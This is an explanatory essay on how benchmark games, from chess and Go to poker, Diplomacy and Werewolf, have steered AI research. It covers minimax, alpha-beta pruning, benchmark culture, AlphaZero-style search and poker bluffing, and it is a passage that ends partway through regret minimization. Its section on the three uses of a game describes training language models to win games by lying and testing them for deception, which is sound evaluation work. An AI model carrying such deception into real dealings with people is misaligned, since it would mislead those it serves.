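# How the choice of benchmark games has steered which capabilities AI labs develop

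## Kinds of games and the order in which AI took them up

A benchmark game is a game that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use as a shared test for comparing how well different systems play. Chess has served that purpose since about 1950. Go, poker, the board game Diplomacy and the party game Werewolf became prominent targets later, and they call for different abilities. A chess program doesn't have to consider hidden information because both players can see the whole board, while a Werewolf player spends the whole game trying to work out what the others are hiding. Most of these differences have names in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

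### What separates one game from another

Chess and Go are games of perfect information because every player sees the whole state of the game. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards that the others cannot see. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the guide to a DeepMind software library of games, defines the distinction formally. It describes a game by its histories, which are the full sequences of actions since the start, including the deal of the cards. It then groups into one state all the histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each state contains exactly one history in a game of perfect information, but many in poker, one for each hand the opponent might hold. A game of perfect information can still involve luck, as backgammon does, because both players see the dice land.

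Simultaneous moves also hide information. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with rock, paper, scissors. If one player writes down a choice and lays the paper face down before the other chooses, the game is still the same, but the second player faces three possible histories that look identical. Diplomacy has imperfect information for the same reason. Every piece is visible, but the players write their orders in secret and reveal them together.

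Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss, as in chess. Hanabi, a card game in which all the players win or lose together, is at the opposite extreme. Mixed-motive games lie in between, and Diplomacy is the one AI researchers use most often. Seven players each run a European power, and whoever holds more than half of the map's 34 supply centres wins. All units are equally strong, so one unit cannot dislodge another without support from a third, which may belong to another country.

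*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example from Diplomacy. If France orders an army from Paris into Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, neither gets in. If France's army in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, that support fails and neither army gets in, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep a supported French army out. The game as a whole is still zero-sum, because only one country can win outright. But *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the remaining player.

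Another kind of game involves talking. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely and in private before each set of orders. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) lists alliances, promises and attempted deception among the contents of their messages. No-press Diplomacy allows no messages, but *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) notes that players can still signal to one another through their orders. Researchers therefore conveniently have one version of the game with language and one without.

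Werewolf adds hidden roles. It is a social deduction game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them by talking. Each night the werewolves secretly kill a villager, and each day everyone, including the werewolves, debates and votes on whom to eliminate. Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate game of the same type. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, the guide to a project that has AI models play it, every character has a special ability and dead players keep taking part in the conversation. A character who is drunk or poisoned can also receive false information from the game itself, so an honest player may unknowingly mislead the others.

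Deception in all of these games means causing another party to believe something false in order to gain from it. A poker player can do this with a bet, without speaking, but a player with the werewolf role in Werewolf has to do it by making statements that are still consistent with each other two in-game days later.

### Why researchers liked games, and which ones they liked

Games have fixed rules and a clear result. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) write in *Leveling the Playing Field* that board games suited AI methods so well because they have a formal representation and an explicit reward. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook won the man-machine checkers title in 1994, told Wagner (2017), in *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games*, that games offer "a nice, simple controlled environment" for trying ideas before scaling them up.

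Games are also easy to repeat. In August 2025, Google announced a platform for matches between AI models in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* and promised more than a hundred matches for every pair of models. Another reason Google gave for using games is that, unlike written exams, they get harder as the opponent gets better. Developers use the same property in self-play, where a system improves by playing against copies of itself and so always has an opponent of about its own strength. IBM's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program from DeepMind, learned through self-play without any human games.

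Games also have human champions, which makes results easy for anyone to understand. TD-Gammon's last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. But Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest between a person and a machine is completely fair. One of their examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which beat two professionals in private matches with a view of the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides. It lost a later live match, for which its developers made it move a camera around as human players must.

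All of this would apply to many games, yet researchers favoured one narrow class, the two-player zero-sum game. Much of the reason is mathematical. In such a game a player can compute a minimax strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. Dafoe and colleagues note that minimax play is also a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, and that a computer can find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. These guarantees no longer hold in games with more players or partly shared interests. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that regret matching, a search technique that had worked remarkably well in poker, is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games and a few other special cases. Showmanship may also have played a part, since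 *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that zero-sum games are more dramatic, with a clear winner and loser.

Dafoe and colleagues measured the preference for pure conflict by counting citations, using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on interactions between several agents. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, around 10–15% of citations in this area were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that the keywords are a rough proxy, and they had a reason to look for this gap because they were arguing for a new field devoted to cooperation. Still, the count agrees with the list of famous results. Pure conflict is also unusual among possible games, since the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games for two players with two options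 each contain some common interest.

### How an Elo rating works

Most comparisons between game-playing systems end in an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised it. It is a score whose difference between two players predicts how often each will win. If A has the rating $R_A$ and B has $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

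where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A 400-point lead makes the exponent −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 10/11. The stronger player wins about 91% of games if there are no draws, which *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a study of the method's use on language models, expresses as odds of 10 to 1. The official conversion table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), has 92% for the same lead, because it rests on a slightly different curve.

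After an event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. *Basic Rating Formulae* (Orr, 2012) gives the Irish Chess Union's example of a player rated 2000 who beats an opponent of equal rating and then draws with one rated 2200. The player's expected score was 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, and their actual score was 1.5. The difference of 0.76 is multiplied by 40, the maximum rating change per game, which adds 30 points to the player's rating.

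An Elo rating measures a player's strength only relative to the pool of players that produced it. In August 2025, a language model could top a chess leaderboard made up of other language models and still have almost no chance against a dedicated chess engine, as Google acknowledged when it opened its platform.

### Three uses of a game

Researchers use games for three purposes, and arguments about whether a game is harmful or valuable often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind.

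A public benchmark such as *Werewolf Arena* (2024) ranks models without changing them. It ran a tournament between Gemini and GPT models, which bid for the right to speak next so that the talk would resemble a real discussion.

A training environment changes a model by having it practise a task and rewarding it when it wins, so that winning behaviour becomes more frequent. TD-Gammon trained this way through self-play, and developers now do the same with language models on games that involve lying. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) is one example.

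The remaining use of games is to test models for dangerous abilities, such as deception. Win rates are a poor measure of this, because a model playing the hidden traitor may win either by lying well or because the other players reason badly. Mirakhor (2026) built a test called AmongUs-X to separate those explanations. It uses Among Us, a video game about impostors in a spaceship's crew, and elicits each model's beliefs at fixed points during the crew's meetings to show whether a lie changed those beliefs. It covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. *WOLF*, a test based on Werewolf, likewise measures models' deception separately from their ability to detect it.

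One game can serve all three purposes. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf as a way to rank models on the communication and negotiation skills that office assistants will need, and also to probe their capacity for deception "without the stakes of real-world deployment". A game used for measurement can also be used for training with little extra work, because coded rules and a final score are most of what reinforcement learning requires.

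This is a case of dual use, in which the same method or skill can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowing what the other side most fears losing is as useful to a blackmailer as to a negotiator seeking a fair bargain. Dafoe and colleagues, who want more research on cooperation, concede that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones.

### The order of the headline targets

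The table lists the results that drew attention to each game. The most recent is from Patel (2026), *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*.

| Game | Headline result | What is hidden | Do players talk? | What a winner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | Nothing | No | Look far ahead and judge the positions that result |
| Go | 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Nothing | No | Judge positions when there are far too many to search |
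| Poker | 2017: Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beats four top players | The opponents' cards | No need to | Infer cards from bets, bluff, and stay unpredictable |
| Diplomacy | 2020: an agent reaches the top 2% of human players in no-press games; 2022: Meta's Cicero plays with messages | Orders, until all are revealed; other players' private messages | Only in full-press games | Find allies, predict their orders, and judge whom to trust |
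| Werewolf | 2024: *Werewolf Arena*; 2026: Kaggle Game Arena adds the game | Who the werewolves are | Yes, constantly | Lie consistently as a werewolf; catch the liar as a villager |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 2026: Patel's games between AI models | Teams, roles, and whether one's own information is true | Yes, in public and in private | Keep a team's lies in agreement, or reason together from partly false evidence |

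The Werewolf and Clocktower entries record contests between AI models, with no human champion on the other side.

Research on these games overlapped a great deal, although the table's order suggests that the field finished with open-board games before moving on to games of hidden information and conversation. A doctoral student wrote a Go program in 1968. Anthony and colleagues trace rule-based Diplomacy programs back to the 1980s, well before Deep Blue's victory. Counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind much of the progress in poker, dates from 2007, when Go programs were still weak. Libratus won at poker less than a year after AlphaGo won at Go. Language models were competing at Werewolf in 2024, a year before Google opened its new platform with chess. The table shows the order in which games became headline targets, which is weak evidence of what researchers were able to work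 on at any given time.

The choice of benchmark games may not have steered which capabilities AI labs develop. A lab may pick a game because its methods are nearly good enough to win it, and winning then publicizes a capability that the lab would have developed anyway.

There are five competing views on benchmark games. The first is that researchers build whatever wins the chosen game and neglect abilities it doesn't require, with chess as the best example. Admirers of AlphaGo and Libratus respond that hard games lead to general methods that are useful outside games. Critics of Cicero worry that training on negotiation games teaches systems to deceive. Defenders of Werewolf and Clocktower want to use games of deception as tests, arguing that developers cannot guard against an ability they have never measured. Finally, some researchers want labs to choose cooperative games such as Hanabi,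 where nobody gains by making another player lose.

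## Chess and the view that the chosen game sets the agenda

The best historical evidence that a benchmark game can steer research comes from chess, which computer scientists worked on for almost half a century before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011) argues that measuring machines by their chess had an unintended effect on research. Researchers found a technique that won tournaments and kept improving it, and they neglected ideas that might have been useful for other problems. Computers became very good at chess, but in Ensmenger's view the work produced little fundamental theory.

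### The fruit fly comparison

In 1965 or 1966, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, comparing it to the fruit fly that geneticists have bred in laboratories since the early twentieth century. His institute in Moscow was then playing a computer chess match by telegraph against Stanford University. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, backed the Stanford program. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), McCarthy thought that Kronrod may have been answering physicists who wanted the computer time for themselves.

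The comparison to fruit flies was meant as a compliment to chess. Fruit flies are cheap to feed, thousands fit in a bottle, and a new generation takes only two weeks. McCarthy pointed out that elephants are more useful, but nobody would choose them for experiments on heredity. Chess seemed similarly convenient because its rules are simple and playing it well is hard.

Ensmenger takes the comparison further than the computer scientists did. He draws on Robert Kohler, a historian who studied how the fly changed genetics. Flies were ideal for breeding experiments, so transmission genetics, the study of how parents pass traits to their offspring, came to dominate the field. Flies made other questions easier to answer than those of embryology, the study of how an egg develops into an animal, so geneticists could neglect embryology even if they thought it important. Ensmenger believes chess did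 the same to AI by favouring one algorithm, minimax.

### How a chess program picks a move

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He hoped the problem would lead to machines for more important jobs, from routing telephone calls to making simplified military decisions. A computer could in theory play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon (1950) calculated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this would take far too long. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game gives about $10^{120}$. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

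A program therefore has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's example gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, such as an isolated one, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White. If White is a knight ahead and has one more isolated pawn and five more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.

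Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from these estimates. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine final positions. The individual scores below are illustrative, but the right-hand column matches Shannon's diagram.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +9 | −7 |
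| C | −6, +2, +5 | −6 |

The program works backwards. Black moves last and wants a low score, so the program assumes that Black will pick the smallest number in each row. White then picks the row with the largest result, which is A. Move B could lead to +9, the best position in the table, but only if Black blunders. If $P_{ij}$ is the position after White's move $i$ and Black's reply $j$, and $f$ is its estimated score, White's choice has the value

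$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

A deeper search alternates the two steps further, taking a minimum wherever Black moves and a maximum wherever White does.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose the program first scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. Black's first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse after B, so B cannot beat A and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores −6, which rules out C in the same way. The program has scored five positions instead of nine.

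How many positions the program can skip depends on the order in which it examines the moves. A program that looked at B first, then C, then A would have to score all nine positions. With $b$ moves in every position and an even search depth of $d$ half-moves, perfect ordering reduces the number of final positions to score from $b^d$ to $2b^{d/2} - 1$. For 30 moves and a depth of four, that is 1,799 positions instead of 810,000. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw added alpha-beta pruning to a chess program in 1958, and Ensmenger notes that several others, including McCarthy, seem to have invented it independently.

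### Type A and Type B

Shannon gave the name Type A to a program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth, and he expected it to be "both slow and a weak player". Looking ahead three moves for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond each. The program would also stop searching at arbitrary points. If its search ended just after White captured a queen, it would score White as 9 points ahead even when Black could recapture at once. Programmers call this kind of mistake the horizon effect, because the program misses what happens just beyond the last move it examines.

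Shannon preferred what he called a Type B program, which follows an exchange of pieces until the position settles and examines only the moves that look promising. It gives checks and captures high priority and quiet moves low priority, and it becomes more selective as it searches deeper. This was closer to how people play. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while choosing a move, and in one of his experiments the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in total.

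Type A and Type B programs both use minimax to compare the lines they examine, so the success of minimax is separate from the success of Type A, though Ensmenger often treats them as the same event. A Type B program also discards some moves after a rough initial evaluation, which programmers call forward pruning, and it can miss a good move as a result. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk because it skips only moves that cannot change the result.

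### Why searching everything won

Type A programs were easy to write. Peter Jennings's Microchess, from 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, and its versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. A programmer needed little knowledge of chess and could change the scoring formula without breaking the rest of the program. Feng-hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. In the panel paper *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), he reported that strong players had revised the machine's scoring formula several times without much improvement, and that they occasionally made it play worse.

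Type A programs also improved with every faster computer, so a team with a new machine could expect a stronger program without having a new idea. Ensmenger describes the gain as linear, which is right for the number of positions a program can examine but not for how far ahead it can search. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 30 without pruning, and by five or six with perfectly ordered alpha-beta pruning.

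Tournaments made these gains visible. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American computing society, held its first computer chess championship in 1970. According to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020), a year-by-year history, Northwestern University's program won as Chess 3.0, 3.5 and 3.6 from 1970 to 1972, and as Chess 4.0 in 1973. The earlier versions searched selectively. For Chess 4.0 the programmers "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", in their own words as quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. Ensmenger writes that programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0 won the first ACM championships, although the earlier versions won the first three.

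A Type B program won the first three championships, and its developers gave up the method while they were still winning, so they cannot have switched because of defeat. Tournaments probably did more to spread the new method than to produce it, since many other programmers modeled their work on Chess 4.5, a later version of the program.

Later results also favored deeper search. Belle won a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship so convincingly that *A Short History of Computer Chess* (Marsland, 1990) called the win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could make up for a lack of chess knowledge. AI researchers had been slow to accept this. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, began as a selective program and switched to full-width search when its developers got a faster computer. Selective (Type B) programs had not quite disappeared, and one from the University of Alberta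 tied for second place in New York that same year.

Chess also made progress easy to measure because it had a written notation, centuries of recorded games and a rating system. Programmers could test a change against known positions and report the improvement as a number. AI researchers had made many predictions that failed, and in the 1970s Britain's critical Lighthill Report led to cuts in AI funding. Ensmenger argues that steady progress at chess was especially valuable to the field in those years, when researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had nothing comparable to show.

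### McCarthy's complaint about sport

McCarthy helped start computer chess and became one of its sharpest critics. In 1989 he told an audience of chess programmers that most of them were either sportsmen or businessmen, and that neither group had much reason to publish how its programs worked. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. He wrote that they would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

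McCarthy named three human habits that chess programs had given up or never acquired. People ignore most of the available moves. Early programs did this too, until programmers found that the programs sometimes discarded good moves and that computers were fast enough to examine every move. People also reason by analogy. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position, whereas the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and consider how they affect each other. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. People would play almost as well as before, but existing programs could not search deeply enough.

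Schaeffer, who wrote Chinook, had made a similar complaint on the 1991 panel. He argued that because faster programs played better, programmers had more reason to make part of a program 10% faster than to spend years on one that could learn. He also predicted that conventional methods would not beat the world champion for a long time. Deep Blue did so six years later, using 480 custom chips to examine 200 million positions per second. The critics had underestimated how well search could play chess, but Deep Blue's win doesn't answer their complaint that the methods were of little use elsewhere.

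McCarthy wanted to keep chess but hold tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines, so that a better idea would count for more than a bigger computer. David Wilkins, another member of the 1991 panel, suggested giving programs the rules of an unfamiliar game at the start of a match. Either change would have rewarded different research without abandoning board games. Ensmenger himself concludes that the problem was less chess than what minimax had turned it into. This evidence suggests that the rules of the contest steered research at least as much as the choice of game did.

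### Would Go have led somewhere else?

Ensmenger suggests that choosing another game, particularly Go, might have taken AI research in a very different direction. A Go player can have up to 361 possible moves, far too many for the method that worked at chess. McCarthy thought a Go program would have to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each separately. Wilkins expected that a successful program would have to plan and pursue goals, and that Go would encourage work on machine learning.

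Nobody can know what would have happened if AI researchers had focused on Go instead of chess in the 1970s, but some did work on Go in those years. They had a Go program by 1968, and two decades later McCarthy estimated that the best one was still twenty levels below the world champion, compared with three for chess. Far fewer people worked on Go, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it does suggest that a harder game can yield weak programs for a long time. When AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, it used neural networks trained on hardware that no laboratory had in 1970.

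The steady increase in computer speed offers another, simpler explanation of what happened in chess. Full-width search made the best use of faster computers, and Cray Blitz's programmers changed methods because a faster machine had become available. On this account, chess mainly gave researchers a place where brute force worked, rather than pushing them towards it. Ensmenger would reply that the choice of game matters, since the same computers did little for a Go program that searched in the same way.

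Another difficulty with this view is that the chess programmers may have had limited influence on the rest of AI. Ensmenger claims that deep search and minimax came to dominate AI research as a whole in the mid-twentieth century, but McCarthy recalled colleagues in computer science who considered chess a backwater. In the 1970s, McCarthy explained to a manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, how a student's chess program could help with recognizing complex patterns generally. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support in the published dissertation. Wilkins also remarked on how little funding chess received.

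*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) also describes an early field with no common agenda. McCarthy's group at Stanford worked on formal logic, Newell and Simon at Carnegie Mellon tried to imitate human thinking, and Minsky at MIT expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules. They could not agree on how to judge one another's work, and chess was only one of several small problems on which they demonstrated their ideas. There is good evidence that tournaments steered chess programming, but much weaker evidence that chess steered the rest of AI.

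Chess research also produced some techniques that were useful elsewhere in AI. Wilkins listed several that had spread, including iterative deepening, in which a program searches one step ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out. This was less than the founders had hoped for, but it did more than improve chess programs.

### From chess tournaments to benchmarks in general

Koch and Peterson think the decisive steering came later, from benchmarks that were not games. In the mid-1980s DARPA, tired of funding projects whose progress it could not measure, began to run speech recognition competitions in which each team's program had to transcribe recordings it had never processed. In 1987 BBN's statistical model narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's system of hand-written rules. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models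 as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the matter.

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from across the field and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They found that work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew very rapidly from 2013, while the number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly flat. They call the result a monoculture, a farming term for planting a single crop. They attribute it partly to career incentives, because if a paper needs a record score to be accepted, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best system. They also credit benchmarking with much of the field's most dramatic progress, so they don't regard the monoculture simply as a failure.

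The cause is as hard to isolate here as it was in chess. Deep learning took off when researchers got large collections of data and graphics chips fast enough to train big networks, and Koch and Peterson credit both with a large part in its rise. The later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which the networks excelled. Because the networks were hard to understand, reviewers had more trouble judging them in other ways, which made benchmarks more important. This account is more plausible than one in which the test came first and the research followed.

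Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024) has almost the same title as McCarthy's review. They use "sport" to mean competition for recognition within a community, under standard rules and with standard objectives. One of their cases shows why researchers wanted such standards. In the early 1960s, two Bell Labs researchers collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and shared them with other laboratories. One method of recognizing characters had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own tests but scored only 19.6% on the shared set, a gap researchers would not have discovered without a common test.

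They use the Netflix Prize as their case against competition. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Around 40,000 teams worked on the problem for up to three years, and the winning team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. The company had also begun streaming films in the meantime, so it could observe what people watched, and predicting their ratings no longer mattered much.

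Publicity is part of the appeal of benchmarks, as it was with chess. McCarthy suspected in 1997 that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) similarly describes the benchmarks that AI developers now highlight as flexible narrative devices that put market positioning ahead of scientific evaluation.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

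Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, accepts nearly all of these criticisms in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, including that benchmarks can narrow research, invite gaming and favour large companies. But he thinks the critics haven't explained why benchmarks worked: "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." According to statistical theory, test data should be kept secret. Researchers instead put it on the internet and competed over it for years, which in theory should have made their scores meaningless.

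Hardt's explanation is that models' rankings are much more reliable than their scores. Researchers often tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, before moving to the much larger ImageNet collection, and popular models rank in largely the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot from noisy web data, keeping it the same size as ImageNet but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking came out the same. If that is typical, a narrow contest can still identify methods that also work well elsewhere.

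Chess fails this test because full-width search put programs at the top of the chess rankings but made little headway at Go. Hardt's evidence also comes from image classifiers that researchers built and compared, so it can't show what an abandoned line of work would have achieved. It is stronger evidence against the fear that benchmark winners are frauds than against Ensmenger's worry about neglected alternatives.

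Hardt doubts that benchmarks will be as reliable for language models as they were for earlier models. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, so one may outscore another only because its training data included more material resembling the test. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from a wide range of tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

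## Go, poker and the view that games lead to general methods

The researchers who beat champions at Go and poker make a larger claim for games than Hardt makes for image benchmarks. In their view, a team picks a game that existing methods cannot win, invents a method that wins it, and then uses the method elsewhere. Noam Brown, the main source for this view, credits games from chess to Diplomacy with "algorithmic insights that have wider applications" in *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (2024). He built the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker and later helped develop o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

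### How AlphaGo combined judgement with search

Chess programs scored positions with a handwritten formula. Nobody had managed to write a good one for Go, so DeepMind trained neural networks instead. AlphaGo's policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each legal move in a position, and its value network estimates the chance of winning from that position. AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then from self-play.

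The program uses these estimates in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring those that have scored well so far and those that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the chance of winning there and adds that estimate to the running average for every earlier position on the line. After repeating this thousands of times, it plays the move it has tried most often. The search explores promising lines deeply and spends little time on the others, which is close to what Shannon wanted from a Type B program.

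In 2017, AlphaZero learned without any human games and used the same algorithm for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Its search usually found a better move than its network would pick alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The next search then began from better guesses. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. This partly answers McCarthy's complaint about chess, since AlphaZero spent little effort on most of the available moves and the same method worked in more than one game. It still needed a lot of computation, because it ran a large neural network on each new position, using chips designed for the purpose.

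DeepMind later used the method outside board games. For AlphaTensor (2022), it framed the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game, and it trained AlphaProof (2024) with a method similar to AlphaZero's to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Like games, both tasks have exact rules and an automatic test of success.

AlphaZero's success may also have misled people. In *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* (The Transcript Desk), Brown recalls that from about 2017 to 2021 most reinforcement learning researchers wanted systems to learn from scratch, with no human data, although this had worked poorly in StarCraft. In Sequoia Capital's interview about o1, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said researchers had come to see AlphaGo's use of human games as an impurity. He thinks this is partly why few people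 outside OpenAI noticed the promise of training on huge amounts of human text. If he is right, a famous result in Go drew attention away from the method behind today's language models, much as Ensmenger believes chess did with other ideas.

### Why this kind of search fails in poker

A chess program can look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reaches. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, call this approach "fundamentally broken" for games with hidden information. Their example is a version of rock, paper, scissors in which the first player chooses secretly before the second player does. Suppose the first player's program looks one move ahead and assumes the opponent will play the equilibrium strategy, which picks each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an average value of zero, so the program may as well play rock every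 time. An opponent who notices will switch to paper and win every game.

The program went wrong by giving each position a fixed value. A good chess move is good however often a player makes it, but the value of rock in rock, paper, scissors depends on how often the player chooses it, because that determines how the opponent should respond.

If a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents will learn to fold and those bets will win very little. The value of betting with a strong hand therefore depends on what the player would have done with a weak one. This means a program has to work out a strategy for all the hands it might hold, not just the one it was dealt.

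### Why a perfect player bluffs

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card. The first player can bet one more chip or check (pass without betting). If the first player checks, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet can call (match it) or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

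Suppose the first player has the queen and checks, and the second player bets. The pot was 2 chips and is now 3, so the first player risks 1 chip to win 3. The bettor must have the jack or the king, and the two were equally likely before the bet. A second player with the king should always bet, since it cannot lose. Let $b$ be the probability that the same player bets with the jack, as a bluff. A fraction $b/(1+b)$ of the bets are then bluffs, and the average gain from calling with the queen is

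$$3\cdot\frac{b}{1+b} - 1\cdot\frac{1}{1+b} = \frac{3b-1}{1+b}$$

This is zero when $b = 1/3$. If the second player bluffs with the jack one time in three, a quarter of the bets the first player faces when holding the queen are bluffs, and calling does as well as folding. At any other rate, either calling or folding is better, and the first player can take advantage by choosing the better option.

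The table gives the second player's average result at three bluffing rates. It assumes that the first player always checks at the start, which is one of several optimal ways to play, and then makes the best response to a bet.

| How often the second player bluffs with the jack | The first player's best response with the queen | The second player's average result per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 0 |
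| One time in three | Call or fold, with equal results | Gain of 1/18 of a chip |
| Always | Always call | Loss of 1/6 of a chip |

A player who never bluffs breaks even, one who bluffs at the right rate makes a profit, and one who bluffs every time loses. The rules and the size of the pot determine the right rate. A poker program can therefore learn to bluff without any examples of lying and without representing what its opponent believes.

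### How a program learns by counting regrets

Real poker is far too big to solve by hand. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, shares up to five more with the table, and can bet in four rounds. Brown and Sandholm note that by 2019 every competitive program had for at least six years computed its strategy with some form of counterfactual regret minimization. The program starts by playing at random against copies of itself and repeats four steps:

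1. It picks one player to update and plays out a hand using everyone's current strategy.
2. It returns to each of that player's decisions and works out what the other available actions would have won. It can do this because it controls every player and can calculate how each would have responded.
3. For each action, it subtracts the average result of the current strategy from the result of that action, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret.
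4. It changes the strategy so that the player chooses actions with higher regret more often.

The usual rule for the last step is regret matching. If $R(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$, the player chooses it with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_{c} \max(R(c), 0)}$$

where the sum covers all the available actions. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

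A player in Kuhn poker who holds the queen and faces a bet might start by calling half the time. In the first hand, the bettor has the jack. Calling would win 3 and folding 0, so the strategy averages 1.5. Each action's regret is its payoff minus this average, which gives calling +1.5 and folding −1.5, and the player now always calls. In the second hand, the bettor has the king, so calling loses 1. Folding would have been 1 better, so its total rises to −0.5, but this is still negative and the player keeps calling. After another king, the totals are 1.5 for calling and 0.5 for folding, so the player calls three times in four. A third king brings both totals to 1.25, and the player returns to calling half the time. The four hands contained one bluff and three honest bets, the same mixture that makes calling and folding equally good.

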